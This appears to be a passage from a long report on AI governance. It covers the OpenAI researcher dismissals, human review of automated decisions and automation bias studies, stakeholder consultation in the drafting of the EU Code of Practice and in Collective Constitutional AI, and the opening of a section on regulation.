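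More details emerged later that month. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. Disappearing messages make it harder for an employer to establish what somebody shared, but they are also a common privacy setting. The researchers maintain that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

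OpenAI and the researchers disagree mainly about whether the rules were clear at the time. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers describe norms that changed after they had acted. Neither the policies nor the investigation's findings are public, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company needs to protect some information, such as unrepaired security flaws, and working on safety doesn't exempt employees from that duty. But if employees can't tell in advance which conversations with an outside investigator are allowed, the cautious ones will have fewer of them.

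Korbak and colleagues fear that this has already begun among the people they used to work with at OpenAI. They asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Their fear is plausible, but they no longer work at OpenAI and have an interest in the dispute. OpenAI could provide better evidence by counting the concerns employees raise and publishing whether the number has fallen.

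An earlier episode at OpenAI suggests that being free to speak isn't enough. Constantin summarises a letter that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to Altman on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is right, executives who had the power to act on the warning put the release schedule first. The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

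### The case for ethics frameworks

Defenders of ethics frameworks argue that they give people with different training a shared vocabulary. At the supermarket, the word "fairness" gives a lawyer, a programmer and a recruiter a reason to discuss the rule about 60, even if each first means something different by it. McNamara and colleagues list similar benefits from earlier writing on codes, such as making managers clarify their own views and helping employees think about a problem before they face it. These expectations are reasonable, but the experiment provides no evidence for or against them because the researchers did not observe such conversations.

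A framework can also inform later law. An expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI in 2019, and the preamble to the EU AI Act refers to them. The guidelines list human oversight, transparency and data governance as ethical requirements, and the Act makes them legal duties for high-risk systems. The guidelines gave lawmakers a tested list of topics and some agreed terms, though the EU might have passed a similar law without them because it already had laws on product safety and data protection.

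The remaining argument for published principles is that staff can use them to challenge managers. An employee who refuses to do something can point to the code instead of relying on personal conscience, and can remind managers of what they promised. The dismissed researchers used OpenAI's public commitments in this way. Employees have also acted together. In 2024, current and former OpenAI workers called on AI companies to let researchers raise concerns internally and in public without retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). In 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter about being able to control the pace of AI development. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

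However, endorsing a letter is a much smaller commitment for a company than delaying a product, and these employees had unusual bargaining power because their skills are scarce. A recruiter at the supermarket who objected to the rule about 60 would be easier to replace, and would depend far more on having a manager with both the duty to listen and the authority to change the rule.

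## Human oversight of automated decisions

Human oversight lets a person accept, correct or overrule a system's output in individual cases while the system is in use. Governments rely on it heavily. The EU AI Act makes it a legal duty for high-risk systems, and *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that it is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government in the United States. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight and objects that such policies assume people can provide it, when much of the evidence suggests they can't.

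### What a reviewer can add

A recruiter at the supermarket might catch an error, such as a low score for an applicant whose employment dates the software misread. The recruiter might also know something the model was not given, for instance that the applicant's last employer had closed. And a rejected applicant can ask a recruiter to explain and answer for the decision, which software cannot do.

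To improve on the model, recruiters need information the model lacks, or better judgement of the same facts. Someone who sees only the score can do little except agree with it or guess. Recruiters also need enough time to check each application, and one with 400 to check in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. They need the authority to override the model, and lose some of it in practice if they must explain overrides in writing but not agreements. People also need feedback to learn when to trust a system. Recruiters rarely find out how the applicants they rejected would have performed, so they may repeat the same mistaken override for years.

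### Why mistaken overrides matter

Suppose a model makes yes-or-no decisions and gets 10 of every 100 wrong. A reviewer overrides half of the wrong outputs, which leaves 5 errors. The reviewer also overrides 5 per cent of the 90 right outputs, which adds 4.5 new errors:

10 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.05 = 9.5

Errors fall only from 10 to 9.5, because mistaken overrides cancel nine-tenths of the benefit. The table changes one number at a time.

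| Change | Errors without review | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs overridden | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Reviewer catches 70% of wrong outputs | 10 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Reviewer overrides only 1% of right outputs | 10 | 5 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Model is wrong in 30 cases | 30 | 15 | 3.5 | 18.5 |
| Model is wrong in 4 cases | 4 | 2 | 4.8 | 6.8 |

Reducing mistaken overrides helps most here because the model produces nine right outputs for every wrong one. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. The last row shows that a reviewer who slightly reduced errors with the old model can add errors when the organisation buys a better model and keeps the same review procedure.

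The calculation treats all errors as equal, but they often aren't. A hospital might accept 4.5 extra false alarms to find 5 cases of sepsis that would otherwise be missed.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's answer and the sources it cited. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

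The assistant clearly helped the doctors, but it would have been more accurate without them. The study's counts imply that the assistant was right in 644 decisions (87.5 per cent) and wrong in 92. The doctors' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 cases the assistant got wrong, but wrong in 67 of the 644 it got right. If the doctors had been reviewing the assistant's decisions, they would have increased the errors from 92 to 128.

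Doctors might do better as reviewers in a clinic, where they can examine the patient. The questions also came from public benchmarks, which the model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions based on newer case reports, the assistant, using a model from the same family, scored only 62.2 per cent, so a reviewer would have had far more errors to catch. Still, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of earlier studies and also found that clinicians working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

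### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can make people act on bad advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

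Some of the largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and a real product might be wrong less often or in more obvious ways.

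Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

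Explaining an AI's prediction gives the reviewer something to check, but it can also make the AI's errors more harmful. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. The AI's prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14.6 when it was wrong. When a language model explained the prediction, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss 21.1. Average accuracy was still higher with explanations, because the AI was right in 10 of every 12 cases.

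In the same study, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph. Wrong AI advice with an explanation did not mislead them in the same way. But without AI, their first choice was correct only 11.5 per cent of the time, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change.

Citations had a similar double effect on the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study. When the assistant was wrong and a doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited sources seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors who already found an answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously.

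### Selective override

Reviewers may also accept advice that suits their preferences and reject advice that does not. This is called selective override, and it can introduce bias even when the model is fair.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied how human oversight affects discrimination in AI-supported hiring and lending (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed addition and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then used the results to train a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account, and a "fair" one, which did not. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

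The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals and randomly assigned each to work with no AI, the fair AI or the generic one. Each professional chose between 12 pairs of applicants and could earn more by picking people who had added well or repaid generously. The researchers told those with an AI which one they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

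The warning made little difference, as participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI they showed no preference between men and women, and with the generic AI they favoured men. Human oversight therefore failed to stop the generic AI from influencing decisions. The fair AI did more than the overseers to ensure equal treatment of men and women, but it did not remove bias by nationality.

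Yet the professionals often didn't follow the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI partly to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. Their data support a limited version of this claim. People's stated preferences influenced their choices, but by about the same amount with either AI or none.

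People followed biased advice much more closely in a US hiring experiment than in the European one. In the US experiment, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that participants chose equally across groups without AI, but selected the candidates a race-biased AI favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little reason to reject the advice. Applicants in the European experiment differed in education, income and interview score, which gave participants their own grounds for choosing. Reviewers may therefore be least able to resist a biased model in close cases, where the bias is also hardest to see.

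### How oversight can shift blame

An organisation that appoints a human reviewer also creates someone to blame when the system fails. Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. Officials blamed the police officers' work rather than the technology. The officers may well have done poor work, but a department that gives staff an unreliable tool and relies on them to catch its mistakes shares responsibility when they miss one.

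The same could happen at the supermarket. If it gives a recruiter 72 seconds per application and praises fast work, the recruiter will accept most scores. When a rejected applicant complains, the provider can point out that its software only advises, and the supermarket can reply that a trained employee made the decision, so neither has to fix the score.

A reviewer may not know what the correct decision would be. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that oversight covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and asks whether a reviewer in hiring must accept the provider's interpretation of fairness. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals generally put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. They interviewed only 13 volunteers, but an employee unsure of the rules has good reason to side with the employer.

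Green would therefore hold the institution accountable for oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, though an agency under pressure could treat the requirement as a formality.

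### Designs that improve the results

Defenders of human oversight can reply that many of these experiments tested poor designs. Reviewers might do better if they made up their minds before seeing the output. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to judge each image before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, both doctors and members of the public did worse if they had seen it first.

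However, deciding first can also lead to worse decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US doctors and a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's. Doctors scored 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when the doctor went first, compared with 75 per cent using conventional resources. The 3-point difference could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first.

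These results are compatible because the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial averaged 87 per cent on its own, so doctors usually gained by following it, whereas Xu and colleagues' finding concerns cases where the AI was wrong. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is most useful when a model makes many errors, or when following a single error could be disastrous. It protects only partly, since some doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up right answers they had already written down.

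The order in which the doctor and the AI gave their diagnoses affected the AI as well. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent diagnoses included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when the doctor went first, and in 3 per cent when the AI went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should keep the doctor's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

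Extra information about an AI's reliability can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two aids together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light may also work less well on natural errors than on planted ones, because different models can make the same mistake.

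A second person could also check some of the decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing overrides to detect bias, but they did not measure the effect. In the worked example, the reviewer overrides 9.5 outputs per 100, of which 5 were wrong and 4.5 right. If a colleague checked only those overrides, correctly restored 3 outputs and mistakenly restored 1, errors would fall from 9.5 to 7.5. This would take little time but would miss the 5 wrong outputs that the first reviewer accepted. To find those, the organisation would also have to recheck a random sample of accepted outputs.

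Giving decision-makers feedback is often recommended, but its results are less certain. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recommends showing them data on their own performance and biases. But an article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

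Most of this evidence comes from written cases or simulated choices, and people may behave differently at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where researchers looked for signs that doctors were simply adopting a chatbot's assessments. The researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but it does not show how often they caught its errors.

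An organisation can directly measure how often its reviewers catch wrong outputs, and how often they override right ones, by giving them past cases with known answers. If the model is wrong in 10 per cent of 500 cases, the test would include 50 wrong outputs and 450 right ones. If reviewers overrode 25 of the wrong outputs, their true rate of catching errors could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 64 per cent. The 450 right outputs would allow a much more precise estimate of the rate of mistaken overrides.

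## Consulting affected people and other stakeholders

Human oversight corrects decisions one at a time, after an organisation has chosen a system and started using it. People who are consulted can raise problems sooner, and can question whether the organisation needs the system at all. How much consultation achieves depends on whom the organisation asks, how early it asks them, and whether it has to act on their answers.

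### Reasons for consulting

Consultation can give developers knowledge they lack. For example, applicants knew that the supermarket's online form didn't accept part-time jobs. Consultation can also add legitimacy, since applicants may more readily accept a rule they dislike if they had a fair chance to influence it. And it can be a check on power, because the supermarket gains from fast hiring and bears little of the harm when its software rejects a capable person.

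Each reason calls for a different arrangement. Conversations with a dozen rejected applicants might expose the fault in the form, even if those applicants were not typical. Legitimacy depends more on choosing participants fairly and working in public. To limit the supermarket's power, applicants need some way to change or stop the software against management's wishes.

Official guidance usually gives several reasons for consulting stakeholders. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) analysed 56 documents from 29 non-commercial organisations. Of these organisations, 26 recommended consultation as a way to share decision-making power, and 26 as a way to understand a system's social setting. Fewer mentioned anticipating risks (22), public understanding and trust (16) or public scrutiny (15).

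### From being informed to holding a veto

Since Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" of 1969, researchers have ranked forms of participation by how much power they give people. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025), which presents a tool for developers, uses three degrees of participation from Delgado and colleagues: consultation, inclusion and collaboration. The table adds one weaker degree and one stronger one.

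| Degree | What it could mean for the supermarket's applicants |
|---|---|
| Information | A notice tells them that software scores their applications |
| Consultation | They answer a survey, which the supermarket may ignore |
| Inclusion | They have some control over the product, such as the questions on the form |
| Collaboration | Over a long partnership, they help decide what the software is for |
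| Veto | The supermarket cannot use the software without their representatives' consent |

In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Oduro and Kneese use a definition of public participation that includes decision-making power for the people a system is most likely to affect. This definition would exclude notices, surveys and purely advisory bodies, such as the Participation Council that Amsterdam consulted about its welfare model.

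Giving affected people more influence is not always better. If a hospital gave its current patients a veto over the sepsis software, they could block a tool that would help future patients, who had no say. Affected people may also disagree with one another, and a veto favours those who oppose change.

The way an organisation sets up a consultation can limit people's influence. If the supermarket asks only its recruiters, it will hear about an awkward screen but not about the application form. If it asks after signing a three-year contract, it has little reason to consider doing without the software. It may invite opinions on the wording of rejection emails but not on whether employment gaps should count. If it never replies, applicants cannot tell whether anyone read what they wrote.

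### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act includes rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that lawmakers added these rules late and left them underspecified, and that formal standard-setting did not suit the short timetable. Lawmakers therefore provided for a Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily use to show they comply with the Act.

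On 30 July 2024 the European Commission invited model providers, other companies, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics to apply by 25 August to take part in drawing up the Code. Its AI Office appointed independent experts to write the text and chair four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical ways of reducing risk, and governance. Participants would discuss each draft online and could comment in writing within two weeks. Model providers would also attend separate workshops with the chairs, because the Code was mainly addressed to them.

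Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts published a first draft in November, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. The Commission received the final version on 10 July, more than two months after the 2 May deadline.

The text changed a good deal on the way. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, compared all four versions, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* examined the second and third. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, and wrote its report with another campaign group, LobbyControl. The main changes they describe are these:

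| Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Second draft: providers of the most capable models must assess it | Third draft: a risk for "potential consideration" |
| Tiers of risk | Second and third drafts: two tiers, one of them largely optional | Final version: no tiers |
| Copyright in datasets from other suppliers | Second draft: "due diligence" | Third draft: "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information |
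| Whistleblowers | Third draft: protection | Final version: no protection |

Torchio and Goodger describe discrimination as already optional in the second draft. The campaigners' later date for the change seems more likely, because they quote company papers that asked for it in response to that draft.

The final version still required outside experts to assess new models that pose systemic risks, except those similar to models already known to be safe. It also required signatories to consider whether other risks, such as harm to users' mental health, were systemic. Signatories need not give regulators a full report until they release a model, which Torchio and Goodger consider too late. The two researchers still judged the Code "an acceptable compromise" and thought the Commission had mostly managed the process well.

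### Complaints about company influence

Corporate Europe Observatory found that 15 of the organisations on the reported list for the provider workshops, nearly half, were American companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and their own meetings were crowded. Participants in those meetings had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where others could vote for the questions they preferred. The AI Office would normally consider the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or comment in writing during the meeting. The Commission had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops, but the campaigners' sources said it did not.

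Asked about these findings, a Commission spokesperson told Euronews that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own invitation, which offered the separate workshops only to model providers. The Commission's timeline lists the fourth provider workshops for late March 2025. Earlier that month, the chairs were still only planning extra workshops for civil society (European Commission, 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*). One participant said that when the civil society workshop took place, the organisers warned that only minor changes were possible.

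A better defence of the workshops than the spokesperson's is that providers know how their models work and would have to carry out the measures, so the chairs had good reason to question them closely. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. Google, unlike the campaigners, complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Those stakeholders did heavily outnumber developers, but they did not have greater access to the chairs.

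Companies' access to the drafters does not prove that they influenced the text. The most direct evidence of influence is that Google and Microsoft used identical wording in their papers to ask the drafters to make discrimination an optional risk, and the third draft then did so. The chairs may have had other reasons for the change, and the campaigners did not see their deliberations. Companies also did not get everything they wanted. They objected to having to prove that they had respected copyright, but Torchio and Goodger found that the final version still required this of providers, though only for material collected from the web. The drafters also removed the two tiers of risk, which critics, many of them in civil society, had opposed.

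Companies also had influence because they could refuse to sign. A voluntary code with no major signatories would have been almost useless, so together the companies came close to having a veto. One civil society representative told the campaigners that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". When the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders walked out in protest, the work continued without it. By September 2025 only one of the largest companies had refused to sign.

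The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the campaigners prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, had agreed in 2023 to help Microsoft introduce an AI product in French companies. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments for the drafters. Whoever writes such summaries can influence which arguments the drafters notice. However, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted said that ties like Wavestone's do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

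### A constitution with public input

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public help write the rules for a language model. They built on Constitutional AI, a training method that uses a list of principles called a constitution. The model picks which of two possible answers better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones it picked.

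In the experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

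The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on a constitution could not meet, such as keeping up with current events. This left 275 statements. Software then sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. To score a statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplied the shares:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

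This protects a minority better than a simple majority vote does. Suppose group A contains two-thirds of the participants and group B the rest. A statement supported by everyone in group A and 65 per cent of group B has 88 per cent support overall but scores only 0.65. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups is slightly less popular overall but scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

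The researchers chose that cut-off to get 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and access for people with disabilities. Its principles more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

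To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The public model answered 72.3 per cent of questions correctly on a test of general knowledge, compared with 72.4 per cent for the standard model. On school mathematics, the public model scored 85.6 per cent and the standard model 85.2 per cent. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

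People who compared the models found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models differed by 22 points on another rating, just large enough to be statistically significant, but the paper calls this rating "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in its table, so it is unclear which model did better. The public model's answers to opinion questions also matched Americans' answers less closely than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this was because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, in keeping with its principles on impartiality. Following the public's wishes about how a model should behave may therefore make its answers less representative of public opinion.

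The experiment shows that developers can turn public votes into training material without an obvious loss of ability. The researchers had no direct measure of how faithfully the model followed the resulting constitution. Two years later, *C3AI* (2025), which studies how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had investigated how far such a model follows any specific principle. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, although the public may care most about how it handles these conflicts.

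*Chain of Alignment* (2024) has since developed the idea by combining public wishes with expert knowledge. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) regards the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI, but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this objection, since either group could keep a statement out. But it protects only the groups that the software finds. If 20 wheelchair users voted much like everyone else on most statements, the software would place them in a larger group, and their objection to one statement would hardly affect its score.

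### Consultation in ordinary AI projects

Most AI projects involve far less consultation than either of these. Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who develop AI commercially and interviewed ten of them. The most common reason for involving stakeholders, which 58 per cent selected, was to understand their needs. Only 11 per cent wanted to give some control to the people their system affected.

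Developers also chose participants on commercial grounds. Typical users took part in 58 per cent of projects. While 28 per cent of respondents said their system affected the general public, only 4 per cent had involved the public, so at most one in seven of those who reported this effect had done so. Similarly, 32 per cent said their system affected people who do not use it, such as the supermarket's applicants, but only 11 per cent had involved them. Developers were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it.

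Developers mostly asked outsiders to try a prototype (42 per cent) or test how easy the product was to use (41 per cent). By then they had usually settled the product's purpose, which limited what participants could change. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's goals together with users or other affected people. Three had used outside opinions to check whether a goal that management had chosen was worth pursuing.

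Academic projects seem to do little better. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles about software developed with outside stakeholders. Most of the projects gave participants no influence over their main aims. Corbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they placed academic AI projects on Arnstein's ladder.

It is less clear how often people's answers changed the product. Nearly half the interviewees said the hard part was persuading colleagues to act on what stakeholders had told them. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management was interested only in the possible bad press. The same person also described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Most survey respondents came from a paid research panel, so the survey cannot represent the whole industry. The interviewees were also unusually interested in consultation, so developers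 in general may do less of it.

### Criticisms and remedies

These findings support the criticism that consultation is often done for show. A company can truthfully report that it held ten workshops even if it made every important decision before the first one. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* suggests that developers ask how a consultation will allow for disagreement, and whether people could refuse to take part or withdraw without harm. Such questions may help a willing team, but management can ignore the answers. *Participatory AI* (2025) argues that commercial competition will not produce real participation and that laws and institutions must create the conditions for it. It finds only early elements of this in EU law and warns that the EU has begun to weaken the AI Act. A legal duty to consult before buying or building a system would at least deal with the timing, though an organisation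 could still treat it as a formality.

Consultation can also depend on unpaid work. Companies pay lobbyists to read drafts, while a freelance writer may have to give up a day's earnings to read them. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, many civil society groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole EU Code process. Paying participants and giving them more time would be fair and would probably widen the range of people who take part. None of the studies described here tested whether this also changes the outcome of a consultation. People who depend on a company's payments may also become reluctant to criticise it.

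Even careful projects can consult unrepresentative groups. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because such participants had caused problems in a trial run. They also could not balance the sample by race, because their recruitment company's data did not allow it. They recommend more education about AI for communities with little exposure to it. A larger random sample would be more representative, but could still include very few of the people most at risk. If a system harms one adult in 500, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about two of the people it harms. An organisation that wants both legitimacy and knowledge may have to combine a random sample with people it seeks out for their experience.

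Participants with the most resources may also dominate an open process. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two partner groups examined public workshops where the European Commission asked whether large technology companies were obeying the EU's Digital Markets Act. The workshops drew nearly 4,000 registrations, and one in five registered participants had a link to those companies. Attendance is therefore a poor measure of independent opinion, although participants with such links did not necessarily speak on a company's behalf.

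Limiting conflicts of interest is one remedy. The AI Office chose the Code's chairs partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome, according to the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Independent chairs were evidently not enough to prevent the dispute, since the campaigners' main complaints were about the provider workshops and the consultants. Torchio and Goodger want official rules for drafting future codes, with more transparency and fairer representation.

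The AI Act Advisory Forum, a newer body that brings together commercial and non-commercial interests, elected one co-chair from each side in November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This guarantees non-commercial members a role in running the meetings, but it is too soon to know whether it will affect decisions. Companies still have an advantage over the Code itself, because the AI Office will send any updated text to the signatories for their consideration (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

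### What a record of consultation should show

An outsider can judge whether a consultation mattered only by comparing what people asked for with what the organisation then did. A useful record for the supermarket might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Plan before the consultation | Keep the form and the rule about scores below 60 |
| Participants, their interests and who paid them | Twelve rejected applicants and a carers' charity, whom the supermarket paid for their time |
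| Decisions still open | The form and the rule, but not the contract with the provider |
| Requests | Accept part-time jobs on the form, and open every application |
| Response, reason and decision-maker | The head of recruitment changed the form but kept the rule to save time |
| Separate meetings | Two with the provider, with minutes |

The original plan matters because, without it, a company could take credit for listening when it had already decided on a change. The refused request matters just as much because it shows the limits of the applicants' influence. In this example, they corrected one source of false employment gaps but had no effect on the rule that keeps low-scoring applications unread.

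The EU Code meets part of this standard. Anyone can compare the published drafts and see that whistleblower protection was dropped from them. But without minutes of the provider workshops, outsiders cannot tell who asked for which change. The number of participants is also uncertain. The Commission counts about 1,000 stakeholders, Gil Gasiola (2025) gives a figure of more than 1,400 in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, and Corporate Europe Observatory counts nearly 400 approved organisations. Some of these figures may count people and others organisations.

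Privacy can be an obstacle to publishing more. In a case about European AI standards, the Commission told a complainant that it could not publish the minutes because of data protection and copyright. The European Ombudsman responded that this raised questions about the transparency of the process, including who took part. An organisation could protect individuals by removing their names but still state which company or group each represented.

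Huang and colleagues published their participants' anonymised statements and votes, along with the code they used to create the constitution. An outsider can therefore trace a statement from the vote to the finished principle and challenge the researchers' choices. To find out whether the principle changed the model's behaviour, someone would have to test the model in situations where the principle applies.

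## Standards and regulation

The supermarket can refuse every request from its applicants unless a law obliges it or its software provider to act. AI laws mostly state such obligations in broad terms. The EU AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk, but leaves the steps to technical standards because legislators could hardly list the right tests for hiring software, exam scoring and surgical robots. It also requires an assessment of each system before it goes on sale. The standards took longer than planned, and the EU has since postponed the duties that depend on them.

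### From a legal duty to a procedure

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. High-risk systems may be sold if they meet detailed requirements. These systems include safety components of regulated products, such as surgical robots, and systems with sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Most other AI software carries few or no new duties. General-purpose models have separate rules.

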